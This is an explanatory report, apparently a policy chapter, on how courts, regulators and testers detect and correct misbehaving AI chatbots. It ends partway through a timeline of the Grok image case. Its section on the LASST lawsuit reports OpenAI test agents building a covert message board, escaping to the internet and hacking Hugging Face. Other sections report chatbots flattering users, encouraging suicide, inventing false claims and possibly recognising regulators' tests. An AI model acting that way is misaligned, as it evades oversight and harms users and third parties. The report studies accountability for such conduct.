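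Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so had to act only once someone told it about an obvious violation. German courts do give search engines this protection for ordinary results, because a search engine can't check every website and people need it to find anything online. The judges refused to extend it to the AI overview, for reasons that could apply to many other AI systems:

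- The overview answered the question in its own words, with its own structure and advice.
- Some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher at all.
- Google could compare the overview with its sources without contacting the websites' owners.
- People can use a search engine perfectly well without an AI overview.
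- If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

Google also argued that users could check the overview by clicking on its links. The court was not persuaded, since a newspaper can't escape liability for a false headline by printing the correct story inside. It added that the overview would be of little use if users had to check every link.

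The court banned eight statements about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused to ban two others. One was that the companies worked with a debt collector. The court found this not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the companies had not shown that it was false. The other was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The judges found that neither overview contained this statement, although the screenshot reproduced in the judgment ends with almost the same words.

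By the time of the ruling, Google's overview had changed and even warned users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still issued the injunction, because Google had not signed an undertaking and said it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. The court in Hamm took the same approach to the clinic's repaired chatbot.

Both German cases were relatively easy for the claimants because an injunction doesn't require proof of fault or financial loss. An American radio host, Mark Walters, had to prove much more when he sued OpenAI for damages. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI because the journalist had not believed the answer, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that the answer had harmed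 him.

The Munich court decided the case under ordinary civil law, because the AI Act would have given the publisher only a right to complain to an authority.

### Suing over an attack on somebody else

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, after the company's agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. News reports sometimes call this the "Hugging Face lawsuit", but Hugging Face is not a party to it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general filed the state's own suit seven weeks later (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

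LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. He mentioned "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. One may be that Hugging Face distributes models for many AI companies, including OpenAI, and has little to gain from a dispute with one of them.

The group alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so it has to show a loss of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, for this loss, LASST relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the attack instead of doing other work. LASST doesn't ask for damages.

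A Californian law in force since January 2026 should help LASST's case against OpenAI. If a plaintiff alleges that an AI system harmed them, the company that developed, modified or used it cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A court in Hamm rejected a similar argument from Aesthetify, the German clinic operator, without relying on such a law. But the Californian law's reference to harm to the plaintiff could also weaken LASST's case. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, not LASST's, so OpenAI can argue that its AI did not harm LASST.

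LASST also has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly" under the computer crime law. The new law stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't establish what anybody at OpenAI knew. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports the allegation that employees or officers acted "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The dates lend this some support. According to LASST, agents had turned an internal software tool into a secret message board and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built a new message board. They attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July.

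Even a victory might change less than LASST hopes. One of the orders it wants would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If agents escape again without anyone at OpenAI noticing, the company could argue that it had not broken the order. LASST also alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without certain safety filters. An order to keep those filters on during such tests would be much easier to enforce.

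OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident, but the lawsuit "completely without merit". No ruling is known so far.

### Suing over a death

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents her, describes the case in *Ensuring AI Safety* as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. The group argues that conduct that would be illegal for a human should not become lawful because software carries it out.

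Garcia relied partly on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. If a car's brakes fail because of a bad design, the injured driver generally doesn't have to prove that the engineers were careless. A chatbot might be defectively designed if it imitates a human lover, lets children in without an age check or keeps talking when a user mentions suicide. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew of.

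These claims are difficult because a chatbot harms people through words. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had become severely ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. The judges reasoned that the printed book was a product but the ideas in it were not. Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. The argument has some merit. If every harmful sentence could make a company liable, chatbots might refuse to discuss suicide, drugs or depression at all, and some people who need to talk about these subjects would lose a source of help.

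On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Google had argued that it was a separate company that had not built the app, but she let the claims against it proceed too. She did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

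In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court will decide these questions in her case. A trial might have produced a ruling that other families could use, but Garcia might also have lost after several more years.

### The cases against OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his suicide. They also say that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that nobody intervened. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm.

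OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around safety measures. His parents consider a safeguard defective if a distressed teenager can talk his way around it.

That month, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned suicides. The other three concerned people who were still alive, including Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. His case may be harder to win than the suicide cases, because courts are more cautious about compensating psychological harm than deaths.

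Other claimants blame OpenAI for what it failed to report. According to Bot Mutiny, the province of British Columbia has sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that a warning to the police about a user could have prevented the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. If courts accept this argument, AI companies will have a strong reason to monitor private conversations more closely, which would reduce the privacy of many users who pose no danger.

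Both companies changed their products while the cases were running:

| Company | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | October 2024 | Messages referring users to a suicide helpline |
| Character Technologies | December 2024 | A separate, more restrictive model for teenagers |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Parental controls for ChatGPT |
| Character Technologies | November 2025 | No more open-ended chats for under-18s |

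The timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced the companies. Character Technologies announced its first measures around the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines did. But the companies also faced other pressure. When Character Technologies closed its chats to minors, it referred to news reports and questions from regulators, and the FTC had begun its inquiry into companion chatbots two months earlier. The Raine case had itself prompted the letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A family's lawsuit can therefore prompt public enforcers to put pressure on a company long before a judge rules.

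### California's law on companion chatbots

Garcia and the Raines had to fit their claims into general law. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, sets duties specifically for operators of companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

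Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. Suppose a 14-year-old girl chats for six hours without a break on each of 100 days, and the company, knowing her age, never shows her the reminder. If a court counts each missed reminder separately, she gets $200,000 for 200 violations. If it counts one continuing violation, she gets $1,000 unless she can prove a larger loss.

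The law makes part of a case much easier to prove. A claimant can show from the chat history that a reminder or referral never appeared, without persuading a jury that the whole product is badly designed. The claimant must still connect the violation with an injury. A mother, for example, might struggle to prove that the missing reminder would have made a difference.

SB 243 also has gaps. It doesn't cover chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so it wouldn't have helped Air Canada's customer or the clinic's patients. Its extra duties towards minors depend on whether the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to ask about age. It can't be applied to conversations from before 2026, such as Sewell Setzer's and Adam Raine's. No known judgment has applied the law.

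### Evidence, causation and cost

American claimants can demand internal documents from the other side before trial, a procedure known as discovery. It can reveal whether a company's staff had warned of a danger and how a system behaves across many conversations. In a copyright case brought by newspapers, a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them came from users unconnected to the dispute. The order was about copying, but a sample of that size could also show how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers. But the public may learn little from such material, because courts often keep it confidential and cases can settle before anyone presents it at trial.

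Discovery also lets defendants demand information from the people suing them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial service, along with photos, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. A defendant may legitimately look for other causes of a death, but the prospect of such requests could deter grieving parents from suing.

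Causation is probably the hardest thing to prove in these cases. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death, although there are exceptions where the death was foreseeable. The number of users makes causation even harder to prove. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died even if the chatbot had answered every message perfectly, so a death after such a conversation is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Families need transcripts in which the chatbot encouraged suicide, kept the person from seeking help or gave practical assistance.

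Lawyers in American injury cases usually work for a share of the award, so a family can sue without paying them in advance. The lawyers therefore prefer cases with large damages and a shocking transcript. A teenager who became dependent on a chatbot but recovered may not find a lawyer. Even if a lawyer takes the case, the terms of service may require private arbitration.

Families who do find a lawyer may wait years for a verdict. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, before a jury had heard his family's case.

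## Who notices that a deployed model is misbehaving?

Every enforcement channel depends on somebody first noticing a problem, and with chatbots noticing is often the hardest part. Adam Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had told their son only when they looked through his phone after his death. OpenAI could have known earlier, since its systems had allegedly flagged hundreds of his messages, but no regulator, association or rival could have.

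### Why a chatbot is harder to check than a website

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, because most chatbots pick each next word partly at random from the likely ones. Location, account settings and earlier chats can also change the answer. A saved chat therefore may not show a judge what other users read, whereas a saved copy of a price page shows the words every customer read. For *AI and Elections*, a test from August 2026, the American democracy group States United put common voter questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI under different account and browsing-history conditions. It got incomplete and inconsistent answers, although accuracy was improving.

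Only the user and the companies behind the chatbot can see a conversation, and a user who believes a false answer has no reason to report it.

Providers can replace a deployed model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust a filter overnight without changing the name and logo that users see. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) draws on over 16 million answers from 12 models to more than 12,000 questions about the election, and reports that the answers shifted noticeably around model updates and election events. A tester may therefore record a fault that disappears a month later and then returns.

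A screenshot is weaker evidence than it looks because it rarely shows which version of the model produced the answer, or whether the user had earlier told the chatbot to play a role. If the company repeats the question and gets a correct answer, the fault may be rare, the company may have fixed it, or the screenshot may be fake. The court in Hamm didn't have to deal with this problem because the clinic admitted that its chatbot had given three false answers.

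### How many tests does it take?

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 1,000 conversations. A single test misses the fault with a probability of 0.999, and *n* independent tests all miss it with a probability of 0.999ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Number of tests | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
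| 400 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations and holds a million conversations a day, about 1,000 people a day receive that advice, yet somebody who tests it 100 times will probably find nothing wrong. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once is three divided by the fault's frequency, or about 3,000 in this case.

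Checking a company's claim that it has fixed the fault takes just as much work. If the fault doesn't appear in 3,000 test conversations, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations. If the chatbot gets the dose wrong only for people with kidney disease, a tester who never mentions kidneys could ask 100,000 questions without finding the fault. Long conversations are also slow to imitate, and 3,000 of them at an hour each would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Software can simulate the user, but it may not behave much like some real users, such as a lonely 14-year-old.

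### What outside testers have found

Most published tests are too small to find rare faults, but many faults are common enough for small tests to find. In October 2026 the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published results on seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Its contractor had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close election races, using questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

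Only 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. An enforcer would care more about this smaller figure, because most of the relevant laws cover only false statements that matter to somebody's decision. The services also failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

The group published these figures eight days before the midterm elections, early enough to warn voters but far too late for a lawsuit. No regulator is known to have acted on the figures.

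Other election tests produced very different error rates. The company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Gardner reports clear factual errors in 5.1% of answers across all types of question. The two tests used different questions and chatbots, ran in different months, and probably defined errors differently. A company accused of carelessness will naturally cite the lower figure, so enforcers would do better to rely on particular false answers, which they can check against the official voting rules.

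Sample size also limits what these tests can find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, collected 400 answers from each model for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). With 400 answers, a tester has only a one in three chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 1,000.

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated a test of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources and 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

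Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they stand to gain from bad results. They also know better than anyone whether an assistant has misquoted them. According to ASIS International, 37% of answers to questions about the BBC's own news had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier test. The EBU published a toolkit for improving the answers and said its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services and media. It also called for continuous independent monitoring, which makes sense for products that change every few weeks.

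A test of only four products had faster consequences. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the American consumer group US PIRG bought four toys with built-in chatbots. Some told the testers where a child could find matches or knives, and two sometimes discouraged them from ending the conversation. According to Combs (2025), the worst toy, a teddy bear called Kumma from the Singaporean company FoloToy, discussed explicit sexual topics in conversations of more than ten minutes.

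OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which had used its technology, for violating OpenAI's policies (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). FoloToy withdrew its AI teddy bear, carried out a safety audit and put the bear back on sale about a week later with what it called stronger protections (Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*). PIRG then tested the bear again and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). In December, Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published a letter whose signatories objected to "manipulative engagement tactics" in AI toys.

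All this happened within about five weeks, without a court or regulator. But in March 2026 PIRG reported finding more than 20 toys running on ChatGPT, although OpenAI's policies call the system unsuitable for children. Its researchers had built chatbots for teddy bears in 15 minutes, and the large AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card (da Costa, in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). OpenAI had responded to the one bear PIRG showed it but apparently had not looked hard for the others.

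### Users, reporters and insiders

Users sometimes catch a fault that a company's tests have missed. In late April 2025, ChatGPT users posted screenshots of an updated model that praised almost anything they wrote, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery and had released the update because the other results looked good. The screenshots were convincing because thousands of people could reproduce the behaviour. A company can easily dismiss the few screenshots that come from a fault affecting one user in 100,000. Many people who are flattered by a chatbot also don't think of the flattery as a fault.

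Journalists can test a system without anyone's permission and publish within days. In March 2024 The Markup, an American news site, tested New York City's official chatbot for business owners. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal there. The city added warnings but kept the chatbot online. The Markup could not force the city to do more, and news outlets rarely retest the same chatbot every month to see whether it has improved.

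A whistleblower can reveal what the company knew, which doesn't appear in any transcript. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time and found that it produced violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally in December 2023. The following March he wrote to the FTC and Microsoft's board, and the broadcaster CNBC reported his findings. Within days Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had used, which was more than three months of internal complaints had achieved.

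The law now protects some of these people. EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's SB 53 also protects employees, but mainly for reports about catastrophic risks, so someone who reports that a clinic's chatbot invents medical titles would have to rely on other laws.

Companies can count things that nobody else can see, such as how many users show signs of suicidal intent. When OpenAI published its estimate of that number in October 2025, it also reported that a new model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. These figures are useful, but OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and it designed and scored the tests itself. It also described the escaped-agent incidents to investigators without having made them public, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure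 alone.

Regulators can run their own tests. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. In more than 56% of cases the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the voter's views, and one chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. The authority did not need a complaint or access to the companies' systems to find this. It then warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. The warning was quick and probably sensible so close to an election, but it did not oblige any company to change its product.

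### What regulators need from a detection tool

If software could test chatbots automatically, small authorities could check far more of them. The closest evidence on whether this would work comes from research on websites. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine experienced practitioners in the EU about deceptive design (interfaces that mislead or pressure users, such as fake countdown timers). Three worked at consumer protection agencies, three at data protection authorities, and one each at a policy-making body, a campaign organisation and a business. Nine people, recruited partly through personal contacts, can't represent every European regulator, but few people do this work.

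The practitioners described detection as only an early step in enforcement. They sweep many websites, choose a few to pursue, gather further information, establish a violation and take action. Some then check whether the company has kept its promise. The number of cases falls sharply along the way. One official at a consumer agency said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". A tool that finds 30,000 suspicious websites therefore doesn't help much unless it also helps to pick the worst 20.

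Enforcement officials need evidence that can survive a challenge in court. This means time-stamped screenshots or recordings, a documented chain from the first visit to the final decision, and a method that an outside expert can repeat. They also have to prove that the company breached a particular legal provision, because it can't be fined just for using a design that researchers classify as manipulative. Some facts don't appear on the screen, so to prove that a warning of "only two left" is false, an official may have to ask the company for its stock records or inspect its premises.

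Rossi and Parkin compared these needs with nine detection tools from academic research. All nine could help with a first sweep. But the data they collect usually lacks time stamps, and only four, all for cookie banners, look for legal violations. The tools based on large language models used commercial models, which raises confidentiality problems and makes results harder to verify. Researchers generally want a tool that recognises many kinds of manipulation, whereas an authority usually runs a campaign against one practice in one sector.

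The nine officials disagreed about language models. One said that a model had found more possible problems on a set of websites than the staff had, and that many of its suggestions were useful. Others had seen models report faults that didn't exist. None would let software decide whether somebody had broken the law.

The interviews did not cover chatbots, where most of these difficulties are likely to be worse. Some companies already block visits from government internet addresses, and a chatbot's provider could similarly learn to recognise a regulator's test questions. The practitioners also expected that companies wanting to avoid scrutiny might move deception from the visible page to their own servers, where nearly everything that matters in a chatbot already happens.

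The study suggests that automation would work first for checking whether a chatbot truthfully answers "Are you human?", because the question is narrow and a clear legal rule covers it. Software could ask it on 10,000 websites and save a time-stamped record of each answer. There is no comparable rule that a program could use to decide when a companion chatbot's expression of sadness at a goodbye becomes unlawful manipulation.

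### What incident databases record

Incident databases collect reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Anyone can submit a published report to the first, and editors review it. The second gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Enforcers can search these databases for earlier cases involving the same company, and deployers can find out what went wrong for others.

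OECD's *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims*, the entry on the clinic with the invented specialist titles, shows the limits of this method. According to its AI-generated summary, the court held the doctors liable, but the judgment was against their company. The summary describes the ruling, so it was written in May 2026 or later, at least 13 months after the consumer association recorded the false answers. Anyone watching the database for early warnings would have heard about the chatbot long after the clinic had repaired it.

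Databases built on published reports contain what journalists consider news, such as a death, a strange conversation or an incident involving a famous company. They miss problems like 2,000 slightly wrong refund promises. Countries with many English-language news sites are probably overrepresented. Confidential settlements and complaints that an authority handles quietly may never appear.

Counting entries can therefore be misleading. Suppose a database contains 50 incidents for a chatbot with a billion users and two for a companion app with 50,000. The chatbot looks 25 times worse by count, but the app has 800 times as many recorded incidents per user. The per-user comparison is also doubtful, because reporters pay much more attention to the chatbot and the app may have had more than two incidents. The databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they are a poor basis for estimating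 how often it happens.

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps, since it doesn't depend on a journalist's interest. But the AI Act's reporting duties leave out many chatbots, and a company has to notice an incident before it can report it.

### Access to conversations and models

Each type of enforcer tends to see the misbehaviour that its usual sources bring to light:

| Enforcer | Where the first evidence usually comes from | What it easily misses |
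|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | Complaints, news reports | False claims that the person concerned never sees |
| AI Office | Companies' documents and incident reports | Problems that the company has not recorded |
| Attorneys general | News reports, families' lawsuits | Small products without publicity |
| Consumer associations | Their own tests, customers' complaints | Rare faults and slow manipulation |
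| Competitors | Their own engineers' tests | Harm that doesn't cost them customers |
| Injured people and campaign groups | The victim's own chat history | What the chatbot told everyone else |

Access to a provider's logs (its stored conversations) would help with most of the gaps in the right-hand column. A random sample of 3,000 real conversations has the same 95% chance of including a one-in-1,000 fault as 3,000 tests do, and it also includes the kidney patients and lonely teenagers whom testers find hard to imitate. Somebody still has to recognise the fault, and at five minutes per conversation, reading the sample would take 250 hours. But once investigators know what to look for, they can search all the logs to find out how many people received the same answer and when the company could first have noticed.

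Letting an authority read people's conversations with chatbots raises a serious privacy objection. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing their names doesn't always hide who they are. The authority could reduce the intrusion by having the company run a supervised search and hand over only the matching passages. That still requires some trust in the company, so the authority would have to check a small random sample of conversations itself.

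Logs are also useless if they are deleted before anyone asks for them. The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. For most chatbots, an enforcer has to order the company to preserve its data, and it can do that only once it suspects a problem.

If an expert had access to the exact model version, hidden instructions and filters that a user encountered, they could replay a disputed conversation hundreds of times and measure how often the dangerous answer appears. A company could then no longer dismiss a screenshot just because the current version behaves well. The AI Office can already demand access to general-purpose models in some cases, but a consumer association or a bereaved family normally has to wait for a court to order it. By then the provider may have retired the model, so a duty to keep every released version for a few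 years would be as important as the right to examine it.

Researchers outside government could do much of this work. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks, but the AI Act gives them no comparable right. Even ordinary testing can be risky, because providers' terms of use often restrict automated questioning and attempts to get around safeguards. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. Without that promise, a provider may suspend an association's account partway through a test of 3,000 chatbot conversations.

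## Do enforcement actions change how a model behaves?

A company whose chatbot has been proved to misbehave can correct it in several ways, most of which leave the underlying model unchanged. The company will usually pick the cheapest correction that ends the pressure on it, so whether the model itself changes depends largely on what the enforcer asks for.

### From a filter to withdrawal

The shallowest correction is an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. The clinic in the Hamm case used one that looked for a single word. More capable filters use a second AI model to judge, for example, whether a picture shows a real person undressed. A company can often install a filter within a day, but the model keeps producing the forbidden material and some will get through. If a filter catches 99.9% of forbidden images and users request a million of them,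 1,000 still reach users. A stricter setting catches more, but it also blocks swimwear advertisements and medical pictures.

A company can also rewrite the system prompt, the model's hidden instructions. Virginia alleges that the published instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok told it to "assume good intent" and said that "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean underage (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Deleting such sentences takes minutes. But instructions only make some answers more likely than others, and users often find wordings that get around them.

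Blocking a service in one country protects everyone there at once, even from undiscovered faults, except those who disguise their location. It also takes the product away from people who used it lawfully, and it changes nothing for users elsewhere.

Retraining changes the model itself, so the correction reaches every product that runs on the new version, including those whose deployers never installed a filter. But retraining takes longer than installing a filter, can introduce new faults and cannot guarantee that the model will never give a particular answer.

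Withdrawing a model or feature is the most thorough correction, if the replacement doesn't have the same fault. Withdrawal is easy when an older version is available, and much harder when thousands of other companies' products depend on the model.

### What an enforcer can order

Courts usually order a result and leave the method to the company. The clinic in Hamm could obey its injunction by adding a filter, changing the chatbot's instructions or removing the chatbot. This is sensible, because judges are poorly placed to choose a training method, and one that works today may fail after the next update. But companies will often respond to an injunction by adding a filter without retraining the model.

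A data protection authority can ban a service from processing people's data, as Italy's did with ChatGPT, and the EU's AI Office can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk or withdraw a general-purpose model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app developer Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. The case concerned how the company had obtained and used the photos. An enforcer who wanted a large chatbot's model deleted because of false answers would have to explain why no milder remedy would work.

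### Forbidding a sentence that may never come back

In Germany, an injunction against a specific statement also covers statements with the same essential content. This doctrine, known as the *Kerntheorie*, or core theory, exists because advertisers have long tried to escape injunctions by changing a few words. It matters for language models because they rarely repeat themselves word for word, so an injunction limited to exact wording would seem almost useless. If a court has prohibited a chatbot's description of Dr Rick as a "specialist in aesthetic medicine", it would probably treat "a certified expert physician for aesthetic medicine" as a breach too, but an invented claim that he has operated on 5,000 patients would need a new order.

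This limit is justified because the fine is a punishment, and a company must be able to tell in advance what would trigger it. But a model can generate any number of new falsehoods about the same person, and each new kind requires another warning letter and perhaps another lawsuit.

Large providers are more likely than small ones to breach an injunction, even when their repairs are equally good. Suppose a repair reduces a false answer to one in every 100,000 relevant questions. A clinic's chatbot that receives 2,000 such questions a year has a 2% chance of breaching the injunction in that year. A provider whose chatbot receives ten million can expect about 100 breaches. German courts fine only culpable breaches, so the provider could argue that it was not at fault. The court would then have to decide how good the repair should have been, which is the technical question that an order against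 a specific statement was supposed to avoid.

An order could instead set a measurable target. For example, a company might have to test its chatbot with 3,000 questions every month, publish the results and keep the error rate below one in 1,000. This is much easier to check, but it allows some errors, which may be acceptable for refund policies but would be indefensible for sexual images of children.

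Somebody also has to check the fix after every major update, because a filter written for one model may not suit the next. In Germany, the association or competitor that won the case does the checking. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, a company may have to submit a plan for ending its breaches. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the European Commission approved such a plan from X in July 2026. After a confidential settlement with a family, there may be no outsider responsible for checking.

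### What followed 1,060 incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on what companies do after an AI system causes harm. It examines all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-run incident database. The entries involve systems such as driverless cars, face recognition and chatbots.

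| What followed | Incidents | Share | Who did it most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Public bodies (220) |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| Punishment, such as a fine or ban | 114 | 11% | Public bodies (101) |
| Design change | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
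| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

The researchers developed their categories by reading 200 of the incidents closely. They then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to label which actions had occurred and who had taken them, based on the summaries and linked articles for the whole collection. On 200 incidents, the model's labels matched those of human coders for about 87% of the actions and 79% of the actors. Only 20 of these incidents tested each type of action, so one error changes the accuracy for that type by five percentage points.

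Like other incident databases, this one relies mainly on news reports. If a company quietly retrains its model after a call from a regulator, journalists may not hear of it, so the true share of design changes is probably higher than 11%. The share of investigations may be too high, because reporters and regulators tend to choose the same cases.

Hardly anyone except the company can redesign its system, so the figure of 109 out of 112 would be much the same if a regulator had threatened every company. The figure therefore doesn't show that companies redesign their systems voluntarily.

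The study also cannot show whether enforcement caused the changes. Xiao and colleagues recorded whether an investigation and a design change occurred, but not which came first. A serious incident also tends to attract reporters, regulators and the company's own engineers at the same time. If investigations and design changes were unrelated, about 38 of the 112 design changes would still follow incidents that were investigated, because 34% of all incidents were. Even an overlap of 80 would not prove that investigations work, because the seriousness of the incidents could explain both. A better test would compare the same fault in two countries, only one of which investigated it.

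Xiao and colleagues also conclude that regulators' cases lead to concrete consequences far more often than private lawsuits do. The number of punishments is consistent with this, but regulators can choose cases they expect to win, and many private lawsuits end in settlements with secret terms.

### Grok and the pictures of real people

The order of events is easier to see in a single case that many enforcers took up at once. In late December 2025, X let users edit pictures with Grok. Anyone could ask Grok to undress the person in a photo, and the result appeared publicly on X.

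Outsiders therefore noticed quickly. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these people presented as women. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that combats child sexual abuse material, then reported that Grok had made sexualised images of children (PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026)). The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted at least 23,000 sexualised images of children (Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026)).

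The main steps were these:

| Date | Enforcers and claimants | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | | Open image editing to all users |
| Start of January 2026 | | Warn users not to make illegal content |
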